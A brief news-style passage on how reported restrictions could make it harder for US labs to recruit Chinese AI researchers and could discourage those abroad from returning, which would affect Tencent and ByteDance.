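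If the reports are accurate, the limits make it harder for American labs to recruit leading researchers from China. They could also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from returning, which would hurt companies such as Tencent and ByteDance that have filled senior posts with people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.
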